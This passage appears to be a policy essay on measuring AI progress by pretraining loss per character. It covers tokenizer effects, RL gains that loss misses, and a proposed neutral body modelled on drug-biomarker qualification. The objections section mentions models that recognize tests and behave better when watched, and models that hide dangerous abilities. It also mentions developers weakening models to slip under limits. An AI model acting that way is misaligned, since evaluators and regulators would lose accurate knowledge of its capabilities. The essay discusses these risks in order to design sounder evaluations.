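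OpenAI measures its models by their loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If those figures are in nats, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the mathematical model, and the range where OpenAI expects further abilities begins at about 2.0.

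### Why the figures don't compare

Two developers can report different per-token losses and perplexities for equally good models because their tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, differ. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a 1,000-character passage, giving each a total loss of 250 nats. One tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first model's loss is 1.0 nat per token and its perplexity is 2.72. The second model's loss is 1.25 nats per token and its perplexity is 3.49, which makes it look much worse.

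Dividing by characters fixes this, since both models have a loss of 0.25 nats per character. The problem can also arise within one company. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to need fewer tokens for the same text, so an uncorrected chart would make the later models look slightly worse than they are.

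The choice of text is harder to correct for. Repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel, and a model may do unusually well on code that resembles its developer's other code. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of its figures with OpenAI's, not the figures themselves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Even the slopes are only a rough guide, because some text is partly unpredictable however good the model is, and nobody knows how close either company's figures are to the lowest possible loss.

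### What loss leaves out

A developer measures this loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the figure doesn't reflect what the model learns afterward from RL. The figures that oaoage reproduces from Kaplan's post show how much that matters:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
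| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Five of the six possible pairs of models in the table have different losses, and the model with the lower loss has the higher capability score in only three of those five, which is little better than chance. Kaplan had reason to pick models that illustrated his point, so perplexity would probably track capability more closely in a larger sample. Loss and capability have clearly improved together over long periods, and Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

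A limit on predictive skill would also change developers' incentives. Developers usually want their models to score well, but under a limit they would benefit from a worse score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and might stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, but worse than other ways of slowing development.

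Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers toward more RL, which may be riskier. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Taking perplexity through the design

OpenAI proposed the measure and tested it on its own code, so a neutral manager should run any comparison between companies. The manager would need a few engineers and a secure place to keep the test texts.

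Each developer would contribute a sample of unpublished code and set the terms in a contribution agreement. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. To limit such disclosure, a developer could let only the manager's staff see its latest score and release the score to members a year later. It could keep its code from rivals altogether by having the manager supervise the tests on secure machines.

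The first project could use models that the companies have already replaced, and ask only whether loss per character ranks them in the same order on different texts. Suppose developers X and Y each contribute a text, and the manager pays programmers to write a third. The results, in nats per character, might look like this:

| | X's code | Y's code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's model | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
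| Y's model | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

If each company published only the score on its own code, X would appear to be ahead, at 0.24 against 0.25, but Y is ahead on the new code. Each model does better on its own company's code, and nobody could have discovered this from the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published separately.

The companies would then have to repeat one another's measurements, which is difficult because neither will give its rival a copy of its best model. An embedded assessor could rerun the test inside the company and confirm that the developer had used its real model rather than one it had weakened to stay under a limit. Just as KIM-1 was checked against the kidney slides, the members should also check whether lower loss predicts anything that matters for safety, such as success on a test of hacking skill.

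Finally, an agency could decide what the measure can be used for. A reasonable context of use would be tracking the loss per character of one developer's successive pretrained models on a fixed, secret text, alongside tests of the finished models. It would exclude setting a limit based on loss alone. This is much narrower than what Pachocki proposed, but the FDA's 2018 decision on the kidney panel was narrow too. The body should only measure, and leave limits to governments or to each developer acting alone, because a joint promise to hold back new models could violate antitrust law.

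### Objections to borrowing from drug development

One objection is that this process would be too slow. If a body took as long as C-Path to get a fixed list of questions qualified, AI models would probably master the questions before it finished.

An AI agency could instead qualify a procedure for writing new questions, keeping them secret and scoring the answers. The FDA does something similar when it qualifies a biomarker without tying it to one laboratory kit. The experiments would also be faster, since a developer can run thousands of trials in a day instead of dosing rats for three weeks. The agency could also review plans more quickly than the FDA does and let each decision expire after a year. Even so, a careful project might take a year, and shared methods would therefore lag behind the newest abilities. Developers would need the FMF's warnings and their own tests in the meantime.

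Another objection is that AI models, unlike drugs, can adapt to their tests. A developer can train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Drug companies have a milder version of this problem, because they keep the compounds that pass their tests, and some of those may be harmful in ways the tests can't detect.

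Keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly would make it harder to train a model on the test. Testers could also compare a model's answers in the test with its behavior in real conversations, and the method's context of use could exclude models that behave differently when tested. These measures are only a partial solution, because a sufficiently capable model might detect subtler clues that it is being tested. A good score should therefore count for less than a good score for KIM-1. A bad score may be more informative than a good one, since a model has less reason to fake a dangerous ability than to hide one.

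Pooling dangerous findings could also spread them. A neutral body that collected every developer's best methods of getting past safeguards would be a target for thieves, and a single breach could expose every method. The most dangerous material should therefore stay with its owner. C-Path's most restrictive level of access suggests how to do this. The body could send its analysis to each company, run it there, and collect only the totals. The grader project and the perplexity project could go ahead without collecting any attack methods.

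It is harder to stop a few large firms from shaping the standard to suit themselves. A developer that gets most of its improvement from RL would lose less from a limit on pretraining loss than one that depends on pretraining. According to 李, some people in the industry already worry that the planned Standards Authority will create a barrier for competitors, particularly developers of open models. The companies wouldn't have to act in bad faith, since each could sincerely prefer the measure it knows best.

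An independent board helps, but technical choices can favor a company without the directors noticing. The body should invite developers of open models and academics to help design each project, and let any developer use the finished method without joining. It should also publish enough data for a critic to redo the analysis. For material too dangerous to publish, it could pay a skeptical outside group to redo the analysis in private and publish its conclusions.
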